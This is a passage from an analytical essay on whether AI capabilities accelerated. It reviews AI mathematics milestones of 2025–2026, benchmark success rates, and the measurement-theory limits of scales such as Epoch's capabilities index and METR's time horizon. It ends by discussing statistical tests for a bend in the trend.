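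| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Points in a plane can form more pairs exactly one unit apart than Paul Erdős conjectured |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Mathematicians now know whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions |
| October 2026 | Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | An algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time |
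| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | The important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread |
| November 2026 | Matrix multiplication exponent proved to be 9/4 | Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method can do better |
| December 2026 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | Some four-dimensional spaces match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly |

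OpenAI published the faster method for matrix multiplication in October, and Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the November proof that no faster method exists.

The result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, came only 28 months after the silver medal. The level clearly rose a great deal in that time, even without a scale to measure it.

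The dates also seem to show a rising rate. Silver to gold took 12 months, and gold to Erdős problem 728 took five and a half. The next steps took about four and a half months (to the unit distance conjecture), three and a half (to Navier–Stokes) and two and a half (to Riemann). But a different choice of results breaks this pattern. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July, found with Claude Fable 5, and a set of ten OpenAI results on 1 August.

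A mistaken claim would have put the starting point for open problems three months earlier. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### Years open, expert ratings and earlier forecasts

As with the game milestones, the shrinking gaps are weak evidence of acceleration unless the later steps were at least as large as the earlier ones. One rough measure of a problem's difficulty is how long it stayed open, and this shows no trend. The problems in the table from the unit distance conjecture onwards had been open for about 80, 90, 25, 167, 57 and 45 years.

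The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that nobody ever seriously tried many of the easier ones. Even a famous problem may be closer to a solution than its age suggests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before the AI-assisted proof appeared.

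Expert ratings do suggest large steps late in the series. The research group Epoch AI sorts open problems into four tiers. According to its *About FrontierMath*, a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it, while the highest tier is for results that the median mathematician would want to know about. The first problem on the list that AI solved was in the lowest tier. *FrontierMath* records that Epoch later removed it as not notable enough.

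Thomas Bloom, who runs the main database of Erdős problems, rated OpenAI's August results above the unit distance disproof of May. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for it. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers judged that within 2026 AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

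If these experts are right, the steps did not get smaller as the time between them shrank. This is the best evidence of acceleration that the milestones offer, but it is still fairly weak. The experts rank the results but can't say whether the step from Olympiad gold to a first Erdős problem was half or a tenth the size of the step from quasi-Riemann to Riemann. How shocked people are by a result also depends on both what they expected and how hard the problem was.

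Before the Olympiad gold, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning one by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Professional-standard forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann, would be solved by the end of 2026.

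As with Go, the forecasters may have underestimated the earlier rate, but repeated surprises are more informative than one. People who gave 10% after Navier–Stokes had seen months of rapid progress and could have corrected for it. Either the rate was still rising, or they corrected too little. We can't tell which from a single event given a 10% chance, since one in ten such events happens even when the forecasts are accurate.

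Some forecasts were more accurate. Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would revolutionise research in pure mathematics "during the next century". He expected a golden age before that, probably a short one, in which computers would do only the duller work. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes a Carnegie Mellon University team who believe that this golden age has begun.

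### How many problems did the systems fail to solve?

Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a 2026 lecture by Tao, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because the number of problems tried is missing. A laboratory that tries ten times as many problems will announce more solutions even if its model is no better.

In January 2026, a database of attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In October, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released 372 groups of results, or about 9%. That figure includes "significant progress" as well as full solutions, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes. The two rates also come from different problems and budgets, so the increase from 2% to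 9% doesn't measure how much the models improved.

A fixed list solves this problem. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that he considered both important and difficult, and Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 per problem. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results:

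| Model | Problems solved out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |

If the five models were equally good, both solutions would have come from Astra only about 4% of the time. Further runs make luck an even less likely explanation, because Astra solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them. Each solution cost less than $300.

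Astra was therefore better than its predecessors, but the list can't show whether progress was speeding up. A model that comes close to solving ten problems and a model that makes no progress on any of them both score zero. We can't calculate the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so we have nothing to compare the next gain with. The Lean requirement also holds scores down. The proof that disproved the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

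These runs also show that the cost of a successful attempt can be misleading, because it leaves out the failed attempts. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems, and no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. But Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions nobody has published, has run three batches of ten. In the first, in February 2026, only two of the proofs from publicly available models were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In the third, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, two more than the OpenAI model in the second batch. ProofCouncil, a system that calls the model many times and checks its work, rose from seven to nine. First Proof (2026) reports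 that over the same period the OpenAI model's cost per correct answer fell from about $23 to $5, and ProofCouncil's from about $460 to $210.

The sequence of two, five and seven correct answers shows no sign of acceleration, but it is weak evidence against it. Each batch had only ten problems, all of them new, so a difference of one or two could be luck.

Among fixed problem sets, Tier 4 of FrontierMath gives the clearest hint that progress is speeding up. It is Epoch AI's set of about 50 research-level problems with known answers. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest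 problems* (2026). The top score rose by roughly 6 percentage points a month between the first two results and roughly 11 a month between the last two.

But the last score is from a corrected version of the test. If the correction repaired faulty answers, the older models might have scored higher on it too, and the second gain would be smaller. Equal gains in percentage points also don't necessarily represent equal progress, because scores tend to rise fastest in the middle of the range, and at 88% the test is nearly saturated.

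Epoch's list of open problems has changed too much to serve as a fixed benchmark. In 2026 the group expanded it to 50 problems, removed several, and stopped displaying failed attempts. In September it added a category for problems that people and AI had solved together, which it had previously counted as human solutions. A rising count of AI solutions would partly reflect these changes.

### More compute, more attention and delayed releases

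More compute per problem can explain some of the results, but not how many there are. OpenAI used a large number of AI agents for Navier–Stokes, which took 88 hours and reportedly cost millions of dollars. A month later, nearly every October result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Even if each failure took as long as a success, the total including failures is only about 32 hours per result.

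Spending more on compute also helps little without a good enough model. In the third First Proof batch, a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, used about $2,000 of compute and got every problem wrong, while ProofCouncil solved nine for slightly less.

The attention people give to these problems explains more, because a model can't solve a problem that nobody gives it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem. Epoch then tried models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them could solve it at least some of the time. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August was that non-sofic groups exist. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two earlier public models also proved this once people asked them to. Knowing that a proof exists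 is a useful hint, but the models probably had the ability before anyone used it.

The step from quasi-Riemann to Riemann is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's model proved the weaker result during a sweep of thousands of problems, though thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that it took more than a single prompt. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the full proof in about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude and chose the directions to explore, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Those weeks of work, rather than a better model, may explain some of the difference between the two results.

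Release dates distort the timing further. OpenAI's model produced the October results over several weeks, but all 372 groups appeared on one day. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is holding back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem, while a committee of physicists studies it. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that Alpöge had results similar to OpenAI's on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and chose not to publish them. Such delays can create or hide a burst of announcements, but they last weeks or months, so they can't explain how AI went from solving Olympiad problems in 2025 to solving Millennium problems in 2026.

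### How steady progress can solve many problems at once

Even with constant effort and prompt publication, steadily improving models could produce a surge of results. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An AI system solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability, which starts at 70 and rises by 5 points every quarter.

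| Quarter | Ability | Problems solved so far | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1 | |
| 1 | 75 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 23 | 17 |
| 3 | 85 | 67 | 44 |
| 4 | 90 | 159 | 92 |
| 5 | 95 | 309 | 150 |
| 6 | 100 | 500 | 191 |
| 7 | 105 | 691 | 191 |
| 8 | 110 | 841 | 150 |

New solutions rise from five a quarter to 191, a 38-fold increase, while ability rises at a constant rate. The count grows this fast because the system is reaching the part of the curve where most of the problems are. Someone who counted solutions up to quarter 6 would see dramatic acceleration. On the same curve, going from a success rate of 1.5% to 9% takes about as much improvement as going from 50% to 80%.

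Open problems probably bunch together like this. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so many that remain lie just beyond it. A system that passes the level of the best mathematicians would suddenly be able to solve many of them. This may explain much of what happened in October, when, according to thezvi, OpenAI's results included 90 problems from one ranking of the 500 most important open problems.

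The threshold effect can't explain everything, because it increases the number of problems solved but doesn't make the difficulty of the hardest one rise any faster. In the example, that difficulty rises by the same 5 points every quarter. If Keating and other experts are right that the hardest results of autumn 2026 were far beyond those of the spring, ability itself may have risen faster.

A large fixed list of problems could distinguish between the two explanations. In the example, the number solved takes two quarters to rise from 159 to 500 and another two to reach 841. If ability were accelerating, the second rise would take less time. OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be a good start, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company has not released data on which ones its model failed to solve.

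## What scale of capability does a claim of acceleration need?

A claim of acceleration needs an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal gains in capability. Nobody has shown that general AI capability can be measured on such a scale. The two best-known measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, give definite rates of progress, but those rates depend on choices that the data don't settle. A sudden bend in a trend depends less on these choices than a gradual curve does, especially if the bend appears on several scales built in different ways.

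The choice of scale has practical consequences, because AI companies have begun to write acceleration into their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which applies if overall AI capabilities start to improve at double the expected rate and automated research is a plausible cause. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in one year and to 40% in the next. The second year's gain is twice the first year's in percentage points, but only 21% larger in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor.

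### Why the order of systems isn't enough

If we know only which systems are better than which, we can replace every level y with f(y), where f is any increasing function. A better system still gets a higher number, so the new scale fits what we know just as well as the old one. Take three systems released a year apart, with levels y₁ < y₂ < y₃. Pick any two positive numbers a and b, and set

f(y₁) = 0, f(y₂) = a, f(y₃) = a + b

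with straight lines joining the points. This function is increasing whatever a and b are. If b is larger than a, progress sped up. If a is larger than b, it slowed down. So the order of the systems can't show acceleration.

The same holds for a smooth curve. Write y′ for the rate of progress and y″ for the change in that rate. On the new scale, the change in the rate is

f′(y) × y″ + f″(y) × (y′)²

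The first term is positive whenever progress accelerates on the old scale. The second term depends on how f curves, and it outweighs the first if f flattens quickly enough.

The second term disappears if f is a straight line, f(y) = ay + b with a above zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A straight-line change multiplies every gain by the same a, so if the rate doubled on the old scale, it also doubled on the new one. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by the transformations they allow. An ordinal scale allows any increasing transformation, while an interval scale allows only straight-line ones. Percentage growth also needs a true zero. A rise from 100 to 110 is 10%, but after adding 1,000 to every number it is less than 1%.

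Deciding whether progress accelerated requires slightly less than an interval scale. If two steps took the same time and we can tell that the later one was larger, progress accelerated, even if we can't say by how much. The mathematicians who compared the AI results of 2026 made this kind of judgment.

### AlphaGo on four scales

The AlphaGo ratings show how much the scale can matter. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so a player with strength 2 beats a player with strength 1 in two games out of three. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an older chess rating system. A lead of d Elo points corresponds to a strength ratio of 10^(d/400). The table sets AlphaGo Fan's strength at 1 and also gives each version's expected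 score against the weakest and the strongest of the four.

| Version | Elo rating | Strength | Expected score against AlphaGo Fan | Expected score against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 1 | 50% | 0.0008% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 31 | 96.8% | 0.02% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 19,000 | 99.995% | 13% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 127,000 | 99.9992% | 50% |

The same games show progress slowing on the Elo scale, where the yearly rate falls from 1,430 to 1,340 to 440 points, and accelerating on the strength scale, where it rises from about 70 to 23,000 to 143,000.

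The last two columns differ just as sharply. Nearly all the progress came in the first step when measured against AlphaGo Fan, but hardly any did when measured against AlphaGo Zero. A fixed opponent, like a benchmark of fixed difficulty, registers early progress if it is easy to beat and late progress if it is hard.

None of these scales is wrong. Strength is a version of Felten's ExpElo and, unlike Elo, has a true zero, so percentage growth is meaningful. Zero is the strength of a player who always loses. AlphaGo's percentage growth slowed on this scale too. Its strength grew about 3,700-fold a year up to AlphaGo Lee, 2,300-fold a year up to Master and 12-fold a year up to Zero. A claim that AlphaGo's strength accelerated therefore has to refer to the absolute gain in strength.

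### How Epoch AI builds its index

Outside games, AI systems rarely play each other, so researchers have to build a scale from test scores. A single benchmark saturates too quickly to cover many years of progress, so Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

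C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when it is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. A steeper slope means the tasks are closer together in difficulty, so scores climb from low to high over a smaller range of capability.

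Models that took several benchmarks let us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 50%, while model C took only a hard test and scored 73%. Model B took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. With slopes of 1, B is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. A is level with the easy test and C is one unit above the hard one, so C is four units above A.

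A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairings. ECI has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The equation includes neither dates nor training compute, so a steady trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

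The equation does not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding a constant to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice is harmless because any other would only shift or stretch the scale.

The shape of the S-curve matters more, because it determines how much capability separates two scores. In Epoch AI's published data on three mathematics benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong school students. All five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME; GPT-4 got 92% and 1%. If both slopes were 1, the logistic curve would put the two tests 7.0 units apart. The cumulative bell curve, a common alternative, would put them 6.0 units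 apart when scaled to be equally steep in the middle. The two curves agree to within 2% for scores between 27% and 73%. The whole index is most sensitive to the choice of curve where tests overlap least, but it is less sensitive than this example because other benchmarks fill the gap between the two tests.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The choice of benchmarks also determines which skills count. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its skills would get double the weight. Still, the equation predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

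### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gets its measure of difficulty from people instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a second or so, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated it.
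2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits the curve that best matches its successes and failures: chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)). The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The fitted h is the time horizon. If a task's length equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

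Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These numbers imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula to h / (h + t). The model should then succeed at about 20% of tasks that take people four hours.

This is nearly the ECI equation, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulties in advance from how long the tasks take humans, so it doesn't have to infer them from the models' scores.

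But tasks that take equally long can differ in difficulty. Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, raised this with METR researcher David Rein in episode 47. He pointed out that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do it than other people take to multiply 67 by 34. Since METR times people with the relevant skills, the two tasks would count as equally long. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure. Models could already answer questions that very few people can, yet they failed at ordinary jobs with many steps, and he hoped task length would capture something closer to the number of steps.

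The result also depends on whom METR times. On a set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Tripling every task length would triple every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged, but errors that affect some tasks more than others do change it. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they had to use other people's estimates of task length, which were too low for the easiest tasks. That probably made the weaker models' horizons too short, and the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for the same period on their own tasks.

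### Lewis's case against every current scale

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that no current measure is an interval scale of AI capability. In his view, a test score has to track the skill behind it, and that skill has to track what we care about. Both can do so loosely and still give a good enough ranking. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that the first student is 50% better. To compare the sizes of gains, the score has to track the skill, and the skill what we care about, almost exactly.

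Lewis thinks the choice of S-curve is a minor problem for ECI. Across models, ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking, so the broad picture doesn't depend much on the details of the curve. He is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in position and steepness. If AI progress slowed while designers produced benchmarks that separated models more and more finely, ECI scores might keep climbing at the old pace. The fit can distinguish changes in the benchmarks from changes in the models only because it assumes a common curve. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and any increasing function of the scores is allowed again.

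Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share one curve, and he considers the data too sparse to check whether they do. If Epoch AI used only benchmarks with equal slopes, one more unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test, much as an extra Elo point does for a player's odds of winning. The result would be a true interval scale of how well models answer test questions, which isn't the same as how capable they are.

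Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis argues that hours can't measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suspects that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A steady improvement in skill would then appear as exponential growth in task length. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions are consistent with this idea.

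Lewis also compared each model's time horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completed. The horizon roughly doubles with each increase of about 6 percentage points in the score. If scores rise steadily over time, horizons will therefore grow exponentially.

METR's choice of tasks can explain most of this pattern. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings. If they are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon puts another 6% of them within the horizon. So Lewis's finding shows that the raw score and the logarithm of the horizon are nearly the same measure, but not whether hours or their logarithm better measures capability. The line also has a slight kink at a score of about 25%, where METR's shortest tasks end, and Lewis thinks this could account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

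Ord gives another reason not to equate hours with capability. He compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. If a machine's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, the time between failures grows tenfold at each step, though the success rate hardly changes. At 100%, the time between failures would be infinite. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection, and another system could still be far more capable.

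Lewis is right that nobody has established an interval scale, but we don't know how much this distorts the measured trends. When a reader asked how to test his criticisms, he said he would expect the speed-up in ECI to survive a change of curve, and that this wouldn't settle the matter. If it disappeared, he would count that as much stronger evidence against the speed-up. He also suggested simulating how much the benchmarks' curves would have to differ to produce a false acceleration. His objection is serious if small differences are enough, but much weaker if the differences would have to be so large that they would be obvious in the scores.

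### Three replies

Epoch AI says ECI is linear. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Other measures need not be linear in ECI, Epoch adds. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI would mean exponential growth in the time horizon.

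"Impressive" is vague, but the equation gives it a more precise meaning. Rearranging it gives

score / (1 − score) = e^(α × (C − D))

On any one benchmark, ten more points of ECI multiply the left-hand side by the same factor, whatever the model's starting ECI. Elo is linear in nearly the same sense, but with ECI the factor differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ. Epoch AI's claim is therefore reasonable as a statement about test performance, as long as the common curve fits, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection that test performance isn't capability.

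Another reply is to use units that people already care about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends treating most benchmark scores as rankings and looking for acceleration only in measures with natural units, such as time horizons, the time people save by using AI, or the profits an AI agent earns. Lewis himself considers economic measures the least bad option, because a dollar has an agreed meaning. But economic measures track capability only loosely, since a company's AI revenue can rise because it finds more customers for the same model, and a new ability may take years to affect employment.

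Even with natural units, we also have to choose whether to use the quantity or its logarithm. Someone who pays programmers by the hour may care about the number of hours an AI system can work unaided, while someone forecasting when AI will manage month-long projects may find doublings more useful.

The most modest reply is to make claims only about a named measure. Anyone with the data can check whether the yearly gain in ECI has doubled, whatever capability really is. Safety thresholds could work this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes fitting a trend line to each company's scores on a benchmark that has several years of results and isn't close to saturation, then comparing later progress with that baseline. Claims about a single measure cover less than most people want to know, but they may still be useful if the measure has predicted other things well, as some football statistics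 predict which team will win without measuring how good a footballer is.

### Why a sudden bend is harder to explain away

A change of scale can easily create or remove a gradual curve, but it can't easily do this to a sudden bend. On a new scale f(y), the rate of progress is f′(y) × y′. At the moment of the bend, the level y is the same on both sides, so f′(y) is the same too. It cancels when we divide the new rate by the old one:

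(f′(y) × y′ after) / (f′(y) × y′ before) = (y′ after) / (y′ before)

Suppose the time horizon doubles every eight months until one day it starts doubling every four. The rate of progress doubles that day, whether it is measured on a logarithmic scale or in hours per month. On the logarithmic scale, the rate is constant before and after the change, while in hours per month it rises throughout.

f′ cancels exactly only for measurements very close to the bend. AlphaGo's strength grew by a factor of more than 600 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, so f′ changed enormously between measurements and did not cancel. The best language models also improve in steps, every few months, so researchers have to estimate the old and new rates over longer periods. The longer those periods are, the more the choice of scale matters.

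The argument also requires the scale to be smooth, and a scale made from several tests can have a jump where one test ends and another begins. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than a minute, where one set of METR's tasks ends and another begins. When the best models reach such a point, steady improvement could look like a sudden change of pace.

A seam is a less likely explanation when several scales bend at the same time, because each would need a seam at the level the best models had reached on that date. That would be quite a coincidence unless the scales were related. Related scales might have seams at the same point because designers write new tests for whatever the newest models are starting to do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent data points.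 ECI did not include METR's tasks when it came out, but both rely heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check.

Measures that don't depend on benchmark designers would provide better support. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before any further training. Another is the time people save by using AI for their own work. Neither is an interval scale of capability, but if their trends changed slope at the same time as those of ECI and the time horizon, test design could not explain the shared change.

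## What pattern in the data would support or reject acceleration?

The best evidence of acceleration would be a steeper trend that lasts a year or more and predicts the scores of new models better than the old trend does. A few months of high scores aren't enough to tell, because a one-off jump or ordinary measurement noise would look much the same.

Researchers can test for acceleration by fitting rival curves to the same scores. Suppose an index of AI capability stood at 100, 108, 116 and 131 in four successive years. The last gain is almost twice as large as the others, and four curves could explain it:

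| Curve | Explanation of the last gain | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The last score was high by luck, and the rate is still 8 points a year | 132 | 140 |
| Line with a jump | One advance added 7 extra points, and the rate is 8 again | 139 | 147 |
| Line with a bend | The rate is now 15 points a year | 146 | 161 |
| Smoothly steepening curve | The yearly gain has been growing all along | 148 | 168 |

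The steepening curve here is a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², which passes within about one point of all four scores.

If the scores scatter around the trend by about 2 points, next year's score should be enough to distinguish between the line, the jump and the bend. The bend and the quadratic curve will still be only 2 points apart, so telling them apart will take at least another year. Both are forms of acceleration, but the rate stays at 15 points a year after the bend, while on the quadratic curve it rises by 3.5 points every year.

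Progress might also follow an S-curve and be about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models. It matched them more closely than METR's exponential trend did, but the comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizons. The curve was steepest in June 2025. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which implies a plateau of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 719 minutes. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to show that past data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau, not to make a forecast. Its quick failure shows why a close fit to past data isn't enough to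 tell whether a trend will continue.

### Fitting a bend

The usual way to fit a line is least squares. It takes the vertical distance from each point to the line, squares it, and chooses the line with the smallest total. For a line with a bend, the equation is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the bend, or breakpoint. The last term is zero before that date and then grows with the time since. The rate of progress is therefore b before the bend and b + c after it. A computer tries many dates for τ, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total of squared errors.

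Epoch AI applied this method to 17 record-setting models on its capabilities index, from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates, leaving out those near either end, and one in April 2024 fit best.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, because c can be zero. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the extra parameters. Two common measures that do this are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Leaving out a constant that is the same for every curve, they are

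AIC = n × ln(S / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

where S is the total of squared errors, n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. The straight line has two parameters and the line with a bend has four. With 17 points, the two extra parameters add 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC.

In Epoch AI's comparison, adding a bend to a straight line reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which required cutting the squared errors by about 42%. The AIC difference of 5.2 corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1, in favour of the bend. The BIC gives 5.7 to 1. The comparison did not include a smooth exponential, which might have fit as well as the bend.

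### Why searching for the date exaggerates the evidence

Both criteria count the date of the bend as one extra parameter, but when thousands of dates are searched, one is likely to fit well by chance. Scores that scatter around a straight line will usually look bent somewhere, and the search picks the date where they look most bent.

Suppose that chance alone has a 5% probability of producing a convincing bend at a date chosen in advance. With five independent tries, the probability of finding at least one such bend is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and with ten it is 40%. Trying 5,000 dates is equivalent to more than one independent try but fewer than 5,000, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.

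Researchers can correct for this by running the same search on simulated data. They would generate thousands of series that scatter around a straight line, find the best bend in each, and count how often it is as strong as the bend in the real data. They could also choose the date of the bend for a reason unrelated to the scores, before seeing where the scores rise.

Epoch AI resampled its frontier data by drawing 2,000 new datasets at random, so that some points appeared several times and others not at all. A bent line scored better than a straight one in 90% of these datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC, so the result doesn't depend on just one or two models. These percentages are not the probability that the bend is real, because if the original points look bent by chance, most of the resampled datasets will look bent too.

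### Predicting scores the fit has not seen

A stricter test is to fit each curve to the earlier scores and see how well it predicts the later ones. A curve that follows random scatter too closely will usually predict badly, so this test needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves in this way. They are a straight line, a line that may bend, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and five curves that steepen smoothly. The pair of lines allows for a jump and a change of rate at the same time. The researchers fitted each curve to the first few scores, measured its errors on later scores, then added one more score and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last score used in each fit.

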